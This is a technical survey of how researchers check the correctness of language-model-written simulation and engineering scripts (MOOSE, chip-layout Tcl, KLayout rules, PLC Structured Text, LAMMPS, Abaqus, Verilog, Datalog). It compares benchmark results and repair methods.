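The specification can also be incomplete. The researchers told the models to leave a value blank if the request did not state it, and the checker cannot check a blank value. It would therefore report no violation of an unstated rule, such as the one for the artificial speed of sound in Pasimodo. An engineer could reduce both problems by reading the specification before the model writes the input file, since a list of terms, boundaries and numbers is much easier to review.

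### MOOSEnger: letting the simulator check

A more common approach is to have the model correct its drafts using the simulator's error messages, as in the early system that *MooseAgent* (2025) describes. The assistant in *MOOSEnger*, built at Idaho National Laboratory, does this more carefully. It first looks up documentation and examples, then writes a draft and runs the checks described in the first section.

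The system freezes every draft before checking it and ties the results to that version. A draft that fails never replaces the last accepted file, and a corrected draft has to pass all the checks again. Only the surrounding program can accept a file, so the model can't end the job by reporting success. The program also detects when the same error keeps returning, and then stops or changes the approach.

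The researchers tested this on 200 requests in eight areas of physics.

| System | Requests with an input that ran |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 10 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 with MOOSEnger | 179 (89.5%) |
| Gemma 4 31B alone | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B with MOOSEnger | 153 (76.5%) |

Gemma is an open model that a laboratory can run on its own computers, which matters for users whose data fall under export controls. Gemma did worst on plasticity (60 per cent) and fluid flow (64 per cent). The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the examples, the checks and the repairs, since the models on their own had none of them.

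A request counted as solved if MOOSE ended without an error code. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* gives the same counts but says a successful input must also match the requested physics, geometry and boundary conditions. The original study describes no such check for the 200 requests, so the figures probably measure only whether the files run. Many of the requests would also be hard to get wrong. For example, one asks only for a minimal diffusion input that should work with common MOOSE applications.

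Repairing a file only until it runs can introduce silent failures. In their earlier version, Song and colleagues describe how a model may respond to an error about an undefined property by deleting the block that uses it. If that block defines the term for change over time, the file runs but solves a steady-state problem.

They also measured the effect with an older version of the checker, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash excerpts from MOOSE's documentation. Before repair, 42 per cent of its inputs ran, and 16 per cent of all inputs ran but scored below 0.85. After one round of repair from the run log and automatic corrections of names and parameters, 74 per cent ran, but 38 per cent of all inputs ran with a low score. About two thirds of the newly runnable inputs were therefore wrong.

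*MOOSEnger* includes a stronger test, made up of ten problems with known solutions. It uses the method of manufactured solutions, in which the researchers choose a solution first and put it into the equation to find the source that would produce it. For steady diffusion on a square, they chose sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*), which gives the source 2π² sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*). The prompt states the source, the boundary conditions and the solution, and MOOSE measures how far its result is from the chosen solution. The reference solution is exact, and the test needs no expert input file.

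The error measure is the square root of the integral of the squared error over the square domain, and the limit was 0.1. This limit is loose, since the same measure applied to the chosen solution itself gives 0.5. But the eight inputs that ran had errors between 0.0001 and 0.023, well below the limit.

A language model checked whether each input represented the requested physics, and it approved all ten, including the two that could not run. One of the two was a diffusion problem with sealed edges. Such a problem determines the solution only up to a constant, so the request also fixed the average value. The input set up that condition wrongly, and the fault showed up when the solver failed after 50 iterations. The prompts in this trial gave the full mathematical problem, so they did not test whether the system could work out the right equations from an engineer's description.

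The researchers also demonstrated the system on a nuclear reactor duct that bends when heated unevenly. With Gemma, the system corrected three errors and finished in 86 seconds, and the result showed the same bending as a published simulation. The agent could read a published reference input while preparing the file, so the demonstration is mostly evidence that the repair process works.

### What the checker cannot judge

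Song and colleagues' checker reads the input file without solving the equations, so it can't detect a mesh that is too coarse, a solver that won't converge or a result that disagrees with measurements. This is why the two coarse-mesh simulations passed. Running the file, refining the mesh and comparing the solutions would catch some of these problems. The MOOSEnger team plans to add mesh-refinement studies and tests of whether quantities such as mass and energy are conserved.

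It also can't check whether the specified equation suits the problem. Darcy's law holds for slow flow. When water moves quickly between the spheres, the pressure drop grows faster than the speed, so a file with a correct Darcy term gives the wrong flow rate. An engineer has to choose the equation before anyone writes a specification.

The checker leaves some parts of a file unresolved. It does not cover boundary conditions outside the table's 16 classes, and it recognises two formulas as equal only if their text is identical. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's runnable inputs, 27 had no confirmed violation but at least one unresolved check, almost half the number that fully passed. An engineer would still have to read these 27.

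The method works because a MOOSE file lists the terms of its equation. Song and colleagues judge that it would also work fully for FEniCS, Firedrake, FreeFEM and FiPy, and partly for Devito and deal.II. OpenFOAM does not directly show the terms that the checker compares, so a checker for it would need a different kind of specification. A pandapower script names a study and the library supplies the equations, so a checker would have to compare the grid, the changes and the calls that the script makes, as Wu and colleagues' automatic checks did.

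## Chip-design, controller and molecular-dynamics scripts: how correctness is tested

Unlike MOOSE input files, most engineering scripts don't list the terms of an equation for a program to check. A chip-layout script changes a design inside a commercial program, a controller program repeatedly reacts to sensors, and a molecular-dynamics script is a sequence of commands whose numbers depend on the chosen units. Researchers therefore had to compare something else, and each choice misses different errors.

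### Judging chip-layout scripts without the commercial program

Innovus, made by Cadence, is one of the main commercial chip-layout programs. Its Tcl scripts change a design stored in the program's database. *ZhuLong* (2026), which covers similar scripts for other chip-design tools, points out that correctness depends on such changes and not on any value a script returns. The obvious test is to run the script in Innovus and inspect the design, but Innovus is expensive, its licence has restrictions, and a complete design takes a long time to process.

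Comparing the script's text with a reference uses far fewer resources but can mislead. *AutoEDA* (2025) reports that CodeBLEU, a standard measure of similarity between programs, scored Tcl written in a Python-like style higher than ordinary Tcl, although no chip-design tool can run the Python-like version.

Xu and colleagues used a test that falls between these two. They collected 116 requests, such as finding certain clock paths or adjusting where components go. Of these, 54 need one command, 36 need several, and 26 also need programming logic. Each generated script first runs in a sandbox that imitates Innovus on a very small layout, and fails if the log contains `** ERROR:`. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the scripts that pass and judges whether they do what was requested. Its prompt includes a reference script and the manual's definitions of the commands.

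The researchers also trained their own model, iScript. Few real scripts are public, so they generated the training data. A program combined commands and parameters from manuals and forums into many script fragments, and a syntax checker discarded the invalid ones. For each remaining script, GPT-4.1 wrote a request that an engineer might have made and an explanation connecting the request to the script. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, first on raw Tcl and then on the resulting 10,000 examples. The syntax checker doesn't test whether a combination of commands is useful, so some examples may teach the model to write valid scripts that have no practical use.

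| Model | Ran without error, first attempt | Judged correct, first attempt | Judged correct, at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| iScript | 59% | 19% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 15% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 10% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 3% | 9% |

Training mostly taught iScript to write scripts that run. Only 22 of its 69 valid first attempts did the requested task, compared with 17 of Gemini's 36. iScript's lead of five tasks could be chance, and Gemini graded its own scripts as well as the other models'.

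Xu and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini, by giving 100 valid scripts to experienced engineers, who approved 42. Gemini approved 39 of those 42 and none of the others. It rejected three working scripts because their commands differed from the reference. The judge therefore seems slightly too strict, though with a sample of only 39 approvals, its true rate of wrong approvals could still be up to about 7 per cent. The sandbox contains only a minimal layout, so the test also can't detect a script that does its job but slows down signals elsewhere on a full-size chip.

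Newer models do better, but most of their scripts still fail. In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set 90 tasks for Innovus and 88 for IC Compiler II, a rival program from Synopsys. They ran their reference scripts to confirm that they worked, and scored the models against sets of acceptable solutions. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 42 per cent of the Innovus tasks and 45 per cent of the IC Compiler II tasks on the first attempt.

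In 48 of its 52 Innovus failures, GPT-5.5 was close to the right answer. For instance, it wrote `-ignore_routing_blockage` instead of `-no_routing_blkg`, and `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. Li and colleagues describe these failures as mistakes of syntax rather than understanding. That is generous, because the largest group, 33 multi-line scripts, includes some with missing or unnecessary steps. Three other scripts had the right command and options and differed only in a value or its formatting, so a test that ran them might have accepted some.

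Researchers who have the commercial tools can run them. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5 mini operated the tools directly, using scripts and advice written by senior engineers. It produced a layout for all ten test designs, and six met their timing targets without breaking a manufacturing rule. An agent that could search the manuals but had no such advice failed on most designs after the first two stages.

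### Drawing layouts to test manufacturing rules

A modern chip has to satisfy thousands of geometric manufacturing rules, such as a minimum distance between two kinds of shape. The chip factory publishes the rules in words, together with a script that finds violations in any layout. Engineers have to write a new script for each manufacturing process.

*Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn written rules into scripts for KLayout, a layout program. Because KLayout is open-source, the researchers could run every script. They prepared 1,000 rules, each with a reference script and an average of 14 small test layouts. Of the rules, 310 come from a real process published by the manufacturer SkyWater, and the rest are synthetic. A model's script passes if, for every test layout, it agrees with the reference script about whether the layout violates the rule. The model's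 input is only the written rule and KLayout's documentation, not the test layouts.

The most useful layouts are close to the limit. Suppose a rule requires shapes on layers A and B not to overlap and to be at least 5 micrometres apart. Two rectangles with a gap of 5.000 micrometres pass, and two with a gap of 4.999 fail. Now suppose a model has written three scripts:

- Script 1 reports any gap below 5 micrometres and, separately, any overlap.
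- Script 2 reports only gaps below 5 micrometres.
- Script 3 enlarges the shapes on layer A by 5 micrometres on every side and reports any shape on layer B that they then touch or overlap.

| Layout | Correct verdict | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4.999 | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Gap of 5.000 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| Shapes overlap | Violation | Violation | Pass | Violation |

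All three scripts give the right answer on the failing layout with a gap of 4.999, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Script 3 gives the wrong answer at a gap of 5.000, because its enlarged shape just touches its neighbour, and script 2 gives the wrong answer on the overlap. Kim and colleagues include enlargement among the correct ways to write a spacing rule, but at the exact limit its correctness depends on whether the command counts shapes that only touch.

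The researchers developed SplitTester for new rules, which have no reference script yet. It generates its own layouts and uses them to choose between candidate scripts.

1. The model writes 10 to 20 scripts for the rule.
2. It writes eight short programs that each draw a test layout, and predicts whether each layout breaks the rule.
3. KLayout runs every script on every layout. A program groups the scripts that gave identical verdicts and scores each group by how often its verdicts match the predictions.
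4. The program picks a group that is both large and high-scoring and shows the model three scripts from it. The model draws a new layout on which they might disagree.
5. The program runs all the scripts on the new layout and groups them again. It continues until it has added eight layouts or a new one fails to split the chosen group.
6. The model sees the three highest-scoring scripts and the layouts on which they disagree, and picks one.

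The table shows the share of rules that three open models translated correctly when each wrote 20 scripts per rule.

| Model | One script | Chosen by reading the 20 | Chosen by SplitTester | At least one of the 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 37.6% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.9% | 28.0% | 44.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.1% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 23.7% |

Much of the gain over choosing scripts by reading them comes from running them. When GPT-OSS-120B chose by reading, 47.5 per cent of its chosen scripts stopped with an error, compared with 4.1 per cent under SplitTester. CodeMonkey, an earlier method that also generates tests, reached 62.7 per cent with the same model, and SplitTester's lead over it is within the normal variation between runs. The lead was clearer with GPT-OSS-20B, at 3.3 points. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the documentation raised the share of rules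 it solved at the first attempt by over 20 percentage points.

Comparing a script's results with the reference's is only as good a test as the layouts used. Each SkyWater rule has about five layouts, and the test records only whether KLayout reports a violation, so a script that marks the wrong part of a faulty layout still passes.

### Controller programs that are wrong for a moment

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, conveyors and traffic lights. It repeatedly reads all its inputs, runs its program once and writes its outputs, a cycle called a scan. Timers, counters and other stored values carry over from one scan to the next, so an output can depend on what happened long before.

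*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common language for programmable logic controllers. Each task has a reference program and at least one input sequence. The test software starts a model's program and the reference in the same state, gives them the same inputs, advances a simulated clock and compares every output after every scan.

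One task is a shift register with four outputs, Q0 to Q3. At each shift, every value should move one place along while the new input D0 enters at Q0. The reference copies the values in reverse order, whereas GPT-4o's program copied them forwards. In simplified form:

```
Reference:  Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;
GPT-4o:     Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

In GPT-4o's version, the first statement overwrites Q0 before the second one copies it, so the new value reaches all four outputs in a single scan. The table lists the outputs from Q0 to Q3, with D0 at 0.

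| Scan | Command | Reference | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles and its final outputs are right, but if each output held a valve open, all four valves would close at scan 12 instead of only one.

Another program used an off-delay timer to keep a light on for a while after movement stopped. It called the timer before giving it the current sensor reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan and the light came on one scan late.

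Across eight models and four ways of generating the programs, 84 per cent of the programs compiled and 72 per cent matched the reference at every scan. When GPT-5.5 was asked directly, 97 per cent of its programs compiled and 84 per cent matched. The gap between compiling and matching was widest on long tasks. Where the reference had more than 80 lines, 73 per cent of directly generated programs compiled but only 49 per cent matched.

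Chen and colleagues then took 157 programs that ran to the end but produced at least one wrong output, and counted how many a less frequent comparison would have missed.

| Scans compared | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 (7%) |
| Every fifth scan | 34 (22%) |
| Every tenth scan | 47 (30%) |
| The last scan only | 98 (62%) |

The first three rows also compare the first and last scans of each sequence. With every fifth scan compared, the number missed ranged from 19 to 44, depending on where the counting started. Most of the faults were brief, and in 144 of the 157 programs the outputs matched the reference again later in the same sequence. The most common errors were in updating outputs (43), arithmetic and limits (35), and timing or the order of calls (25).

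Comparing every scan still covers only the inputs that someone supplied, and the typical task has one sequence of 15 scans. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) had Claude reconstruct 47 controller programs from recordings of inputs and outputs, without the source code. Of these, 43 reproduced their 4,000-scan recording exactly. They then tested the programs on inputs meant to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter at its maximum, and only 12 programs matched throughout. One pulse generator fell from perfect agreement to 13 per cent.

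Missing evidence caused most of these errors. For 31 of the programs, Chang and Khan also gave new agents one of the harder recordings, and average agreement on another harder recording that the agents had not seen rose from 80 to 98 per cent.

### Tests written by the model itself

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the programs without using the references. In their method, CycleGen, the model first writes tests from the task description, then writes five programs in a separate session. It gets one chance to repair each program that does not compile. Software then runs the tests and picks the best program. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6 to 83.3 per cent.

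The tests accounted for little of that gain. Writing five programs and taking the first that compiled gave 79.9 per cent, repair raised this to 81.7, and choosing by test results added the last 1.6 points.

The tests were weak because the model often predicted the wrong outputs. In a trial on 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 sets of tests on the reference programs. The predictions were right for 84 per cent of scans, but each set contains many scans, so the reference programs passed only 75 of the 138 sets. With SplitTester, GPT-OSS-120B mispredicted 16 per cent of its own layouts and Qwen3-30B mispredicted 38 per cent.

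A wrong prediction does less harm when the test only has to rank scripts, because an error that penalises every candidate equally leaves their order unchanged. A test can also be useful without any prediction, since it shows that two scripts behave differently and gives the model a concrete case to examine. When Kim and colleagues removed the predictions from SplitTester, success with ten candidates fell only from 58.0 to 57.1 per cent. Removing the final step, where the model reviews the disagreements, lowered it to 55.5 per cent.

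However, passing the most tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the model can repeat the same misreading in both the tests and the program, as with the MOOSE specifications. In 21 cases, CycleGen chose a faulty program over a correct one because the faulty one passed more tests.

Generated tests sometimes include inputs that people overlooked. Six test sets for one controller task included an input on which the reference program never finishes. The benchmark's own test sequence contains no such input, so a model's program could pass regardless of how it handled one.

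### LAMMPS scripts: grammar, a short run and a checklist

A molecular-dynamics simulation can run for days, and you can't tell from any single number whether it was the right simulation. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) therefore checks LAMMPS scripts in stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

A checking program first puts each LAMMPS script into a standard form by removing comments, evaluating variables and expanding loops. A parser then turns the script into a syntax tree, which separates each command from its arguments, and compares it with a grammar of LAMMPS commands. Next, LAMMPS runs the script with every simulation cut to 10 steps. If the run fails, the checking program replaces the potential, which describes the forces between atoms, with an empty one and runs the script again, so that a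 fault in the potential does not hide other errors.

Experts then compare each script that ran against a checklist for the task. The checklist covers atom spacing, box size, boundary conditions, temperature, pressure, time step, damping constants, heating rates, durations and starting velocities, with a tolerance for each number.

Eight models wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. In the first, a small aluminium crystal settles at 300 kelvin. In the second, a nickel crystal heats up from 300 to 2,500 kelvin and melts. In the third, a block of niobium hits a longer one at 2 kilometres per second after crossing a gap of 1.5 nanometres.

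| Task | Valid syntax, of 80 | Ran 10 steps | Fully correct as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| Melting nickel | 69 | 57 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 13 | 1 |

The middle column includes scripts that ran only with the empty potential. For the three newest models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7), an automatic version of the checklist replaced the experts, and Holbrook and colleagues consider it less reliable. Of these models' scripts, 55 per cent ran at the first attempt, against 32 per cent for the older models. But none of the newer models' scripts for the niobium impact passed the checklist, and the only correct script for that task came from GPT-5.

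The impact task shows why some errors pass the parser and the short run:

- **Command order.** GPT-5.4 often put `run_style`, which sets the method of advancing time, before the commands that create the simulation box. Each line is valid by itself, so the parser accepts the script, but the short run stops with an error. An order that only changes the meaning, like the misplaced time step in the earlier LAMMPS example, passes both checks.
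- **Units.** With the setting `units metal`, LAMMPS measures speed in ångströms per picosecond, so 2 kilometres per second is 20. Models frequently wrote 2000, which is a hundred times too fast. Both are valid numbers, and neither the parser nor LAMMPS knows which speed the request specified.
- **Boundary conditions.** The request asks for free boundaries in the direction of the impact. LAMMPS offers two suitable settings. A shrink-wrapped box adjusts to follow the atoms, while a fixed one needs enough empty space for the debris. If a script uses a fixed boundary without that space, the problem appears only after the collision. At 20 ångströms per picosecond and a typical time step of 1 femtosecond, the block needs about 750 steps to cross the gap, and the short run ends after 10.

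Models also filled gaps in their knowledge with default values. Several set the crystal spacing to 1 ångström, which is unrealistic for any of these metals. The most frequent error was choosing the wrong potential. LAMMPS has several closely related kinds, and scripts used `eam` where the data required `eam/alloy`. The requests did not state which to use, because practitioners treat the choice as common knowledge.

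The researchers then packaged the automatic stages as a tool for Claude Code, with a guide to fixing common errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote one script per task, and five of the six scripts were fully correct. The checks probably helped little, since most first drafts already passed them. The guide or the extra deliberation may have helped more, but this is uncertain because there were only six scripts and no comparison group.

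Syntax checkers shift errors towards ones that are harder to detect. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that has LAMMPS check its syntax before every simulation. Every script it submitted was syntactically correct, so any remaining errors either stopped the run or were silent. By contrast, in *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, syntax errors appeared in 30 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's failed attempts and 43 per cent of GPT-5.5's, while incorrect simulations appeared in 18 and 31 per cent respectively.

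### What the tests cost and what only an expert found

Running the tests is cheap compared with preparing them, and preparation takes experts.

| Test | Expert work | Computing cost | Found only by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-layout scripts (Xu and colleagues) | Checking the reference scripts; reviewing 100 generated ones | One call to the judge for each valid script; no Innovus licence | Three correct scripts that the judge had rejected |
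| Manufacturing rules (Kim and colleagues) | About three months | About three hours on two graphics processors for 1,000 rules with 20 scripts each | Mismatches between rules and scripts that GPT-5.2 had drafted |
| Controller programs (Chen and colleagues) | Two engineers reviewed 305 tasks and dropped four | About 18,200 tokens per task with CycleGen, 1,900 without | Three of the 157 failures were rounding differences, not faulty logic |
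| LAMMPS (Holbrook and colleagues) | A checklist for each task; reading the scripts that ran | Between $0.07 and $5.64 for a model's 30 scripts | A simulation box of the wrong size |

Of the six scripts written with the tool, only Claude Sonnet 4.6's script for the niobium impact failed. It multiplied the dimensions of the simulation box by the crystal's lattice spacing one time too many, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed the parser and the short run, but an expert found the mistake on review. Expert review matters most for errors like this, since a full simulation would have used a great deal of computing time on the wrong system.

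Some of this review could be automated. In the study of the agent that checks its own syntax, a language model also marked scripts against a list of criteria and agreed with human reviewers on all 50, though someone still had to write that list. Holbrook and colleagues would prefer to monitor the simulation itself, for example by checking that energy is conserved and that the temperature reaches its target, because such checks need no new list for each task.

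Checking the number of atoms would have caught the oversized box. The request specifies blocks of 20 × 20 × 20 and 20 × 20 × 40 crystal cells, and each niobium cell contains two atoms, so the simulation should have 48,000 atoms. A system 3.3 times too large in each direction would have roughly 1.7 million.

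## Abaqus and other tools: repairing scripts with stored lessons and executable checks

After a test finds a fault in a script, example-based repair extends self-debugging by also giving the model a stored example of a similar error and its fix. This can fail if the faulty script raises no error, the store has no similar case, or the stored fix does not suit the new fault.

*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program that engineers control with Python scripts. The system starts from a drawing of a structure and a short description of its materials and loads. Language models turn these into a structured list of points, members, supports and loads. Another model writes an Abaqus script from the list, and the system runs the script and has it corrected up to three times.

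### Three kinds of Abaqus failure

The researchers also had general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro write Abaqus scripts without this system, and sorted the failures into three groups.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step in the run | 45% | The script never calls `job.submit()` |
| An invented function | 30% | `mesh.EdgeArray(...)`, although edges belong to the part, not the mesh |
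| A harmful change to the program's state | 25% | The script deletes the root model |

The first group comes from treating the script as only a description of the structure. An Abaqus script has to define the geometry, materials and loads, then submit the job to the solver and wait for it to finish. Models often wrote a complete definition and stopped there. Such a script runs without a Python error, but the solver never starts, so there is no result file.

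The percentages are rough and don't fit well with the study's other results. Missing steps reportedly caused 45 per cent of failures, yet three of the four models got full marks for submitting the job, and Gemini 3 Pro got half marks. The marks for running and safety are all multiples of a quarter, so each model probably wrote only about four scripts.

Before running a script, VFEAgent checks its syntax tree for the calls that submit the job and wait for it to finish. This rule check catches a missing call without needing an error message.

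### Repairing a crash with a stored lesson

An example from the third group shows how the stored lessons work. Abaqus keeps its models in a database called `mdb`, and a new session starts with one model, `Model-1`. To start from a clean slate, a script tried to delete it:

```
del mdb.models['Model-1']
```

Abaqus protects this model, so the script crashed with a `KeyError`. In Python, that error usually means that a name is missing from a collection, so a model that saw only the message might look for a spelling mistake. VFEAgent gave the model three things:

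- **An error summary.** This classified the fault as invalid access to a dictionary key.
- **The raw log.** This showed that the crash happened on line 45.
- **A stored lesson.** The system searched its record of earlier failures for a similar error and found the rule that a script must not delete the root model.

The model then put the deletion inside a block that catches the error. In simplified form, the repair might look like this:

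```
try:
    del mdb.models['Model-1']
except KeyError:
    pass
```

The repaired script ran, and the solver converged after 15 iterations. Removing the deletion would have followed the lesson more closely than catching the error. Catching it is safe here because the failed deletion changes nothing, but doing the same elsewhere could turn a crash into a silent failure.

### What VFEAgent's success rate measures

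All of VFEAgent's scripts finished the Abaqus job and produced a readable result file. Among the other models, Qwen3-Max and Grok-4 did best on the check before running, with half of their scripts passing. None of GPT-5's scripts passed, mostly because of unsafe calls. If all repairs fail, VFEAgent can write a basic script from a fixed template, but it never needed to in these tests.

Zhang and colleagues did not run their system without the stored lessons. The other models had prompts written by experts but no repair loop, so the gain could have come from the structured list, the check before running, the error logs or the lessons.

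The success rate also counts any script that ran, even if its results were wrong. In a separate test of how well VFEAgent read drawings, it scored 0.60 out of 1 for finding the supports and 0.65 for working out which points the members connect. The system rejects a structure that could move freely as a whole, but if it misread a hinged support as a rigid one, the structure would still be stable, and the script would run and give the wrong stresses.

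### Expert fixes for circuit code

An older system shows more clearly how much stored fixes help. *RTLFixer* (2023) repairs circuit designs written in Verilog. The paper estimates that about 55 per cent of the errors in model-written Verilog were syntax errors. Experts wrote explanations and fixes for common compiler errors in advance. When a design doesn't compile, the program uses the error's tag to look up the matching advice and adds it to the prompt. This raised the share of errors that the model fixed from 79.9 to 98.5 per cent.

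Looking up an error by its tag is more reliable than searching by similarity because the compiler has already classified the error, but it only works for errors that the compiler reports. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) notes that RTLFixer's developers saw little improvement when they extended the tool to logic errors found in simulation.

The advice also has to cover the language being repaired. In *HDLdebugger*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested RTLFixer on Huawei's internal circuit code, which rarely appears in public, and RTLFixer repaired only 28 per cent of the files. GPT-4 repaired 6 per cent, but its task was harder because the researchers removed confidential details from its prompts.

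They created the missing examples by working backwards from correct code supplied by Huawei's engineers. A program inserted typical errors into this code, which a language model had helped to collect from manuals, expert notes and user logs. Huawei's compiler then generated the error messages. This produced 92,143 examples, each containing faulty code, its error message and the correct code.

The researchers used most of these sets to train an open model, CodeLlama, and to build a store of examples. The table shows how many files the model repaired.

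| Method | Files repaired |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama alone | 4% |
| With retrieved examples and documentation | 15% |
| With training | 71% |
| With training that included explanations | 75% |
| With training, explanations and retrieval | 82% |

Training contributed far more than retrieval. Both had an advantage in this test because the same program inserted the errors in the training and test files. A repair counted as successful if the code ran, so the figures don't show how often the circuit worked as intended.

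### When the stored fix does not fit

A store may also return a fix for a different problem. VFEAgent looks for earlier successful scripts partly by comparing the ratio of points to members, and allows a range from 0.5 to 2. A triangle of three bars has a ratio of 1.0 and a beam divided into ten pieces has 1.1, so the two would count as similar by this measure, though a script for one may not help much in fixing an error in the other.

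Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMem-RTL*, chose stored fixes by their symptoms. They worked on circuits with memory, where a wrong output may come from a fault several clock cycles earlier. Each record in their store describes one repair that passed its tests. This one concerns a circuit that should shift its stored bits along and add a new one:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
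| Symptom | Output `q` is wrong in 1,886 of 2,071 samples, first at time 10 |
| Cause | The bits move in the wrong direction |
| Fix | Replace `{data, q[3:1]}` with `{q[2:0], data}` |
| What must not change | The counter, the connections and the ability to hold a value |
| Evidence | The same tests failed before the fix and passed after it |

When a new circuit fails, a fixed program compares the stage of the failure, the kind of error, the affected outputs and the timing with the symptoms in each stored record. It adds a record to the prompt only if the symptoms are compatible. If no record is compatible, the model gets only the current test results.

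The researchers gave six models 48 faulty circuits and two attempts at each. With test results alone, the models repaired 109 of the 288 combinations of model and circuit. They repaired 107 with examples of tasks that had similar descriptions, and 180 with the records.

One task was to receive data packets over PS/2, an old connection for keyboards and mice, and signal when each packet was complete. With the similar tasks in its prompt, a model delayed the signal, but 157 samples were still wrong. When given a stored record about the timing of short signals, it added a separate one-cycle state, which corrected all 157.

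The comparison gives the records an advantage because the similar tasks came with descriptions and interfaces but no repairs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching symptoms and how much from seeing any fix. The models did slightly worse with the similar tasks than with nothing extra.

*RTLDetective* (2026) describes a system that keeps a short guide with before-and-after examples in every prompt, so it doesn't need to search for them. It also undoes repairs that stop the circuit from compiling or break tests that passed before. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) cites another system that raised first-attempt repair of logic errors from 40 to 59 per cent by locating the bug more accurately.

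Sometimes a correct script fails because the test is wrong, as with the MOOSE specifications that led models to damage correct files. In *FormalFixer* (2026), a model compares a signal trace that violates a rule with the purpose of the design, then decides whether to change the rule, the circuit or both.

### Errors that produce no message

A stored lesson is hard to find when the script gives no error to search for. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, dealt with such cases in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. Their system, LogicLoc, finds places in a large program that match a description, such as functions with more than 15 parameters. A language model writes the Datalog query, and the Soufflé engine runs it on a database of facts about the program.

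Some errors are so common and clear that the researchers correct them with fixed rules. For example, models often name a variable `count`, which is a reserved word in Soufflé, so a program renames it. If an error has no single obvious correction, the program returns Soufflé's error message to the model.

A swapped argument is harder to notice. In Soufflé, `contains("keyword", content)` tests whether the content includes the keyword. Models often write `contains(content, "keyword")`, which tests whether the keyword includes the content. Both arguments are text, so Soufflé accepts the call, which usually finds nothing. The model gets no error, and often can't correct the mistake even after several attempts. Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably prevent it. The researchers therefore wrote a check that corrects the argument order when the intention is clear.

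An empty result may also be the right answer. To check, a program loosens the query slightly. If the query looks for a method named exactly `getValue`, the program might accept any name containing `getValue`, or remove one condition at a time. If a looser version finds something, the program reports to the model which change made the difference. If none does, it reports that the empty result seems reliable. The program never uses a loosened query as the answer, because that would change the question.

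The researchers measured both methods on a sample of 25 queries.

| | Qwen3-Max: queries that ran | Qwen3-Max: all locations found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: queries that ran | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: all locations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 74% | 20% | 89% | 44% |
| Fixed rules and checks | 84% | 40% | 95% | 44% |
| Loosened queries as well | 84% | 56% | 95% | 62% |

The fixed rules helped Qwen3-Max, which wrote more invalid Datalog than Claude. They made more of Claude's queries run but did not help it find more of the locations. Loosened queries helped both models by giving them information about valid queries that returned wrong results. The 62 per cent is probably based on 21 queries, since no whole number out of 25 gives that figure.

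### The same rules as text or as a program

Researchers can also turn a rule into a program that a model runs on its own script. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, tested whether this works better than giving the model the same rule as text. They started from programs that had failed on SciCode, a set of numerical problems from scientific research. Two groups of agents, all running on the same DeepSeek model, received the same problem, faulty program and written checks, including the inputs to try and the permitted error. Both groups could run Python, but only the second had a command that ran the checks immediately.

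In one task, the program calculates an electron's wavefunction, which must fall to zero at the outer edge of the region. The check found a discrepancy of 1.0 there. The agent changed the program to calculate inwards from the edge, and the discrepancy was zero in the next check. Agents with only the written rules also solved this task.

The table shows how many attempts ended with a fully repaired program.

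| Tasks | Written rules | Written rules and ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks with newly written checks | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| 12 tasks from an earlier comparison | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 tasks used to develop the checks, with different faulty programs | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The groups tied on eleven of the 15 tasks, while the ready-made checks did better on three and the written rules on one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The largest lead came from tasks the researchers had used to develop the checks, so the checks may have suited those tasks unusually well.

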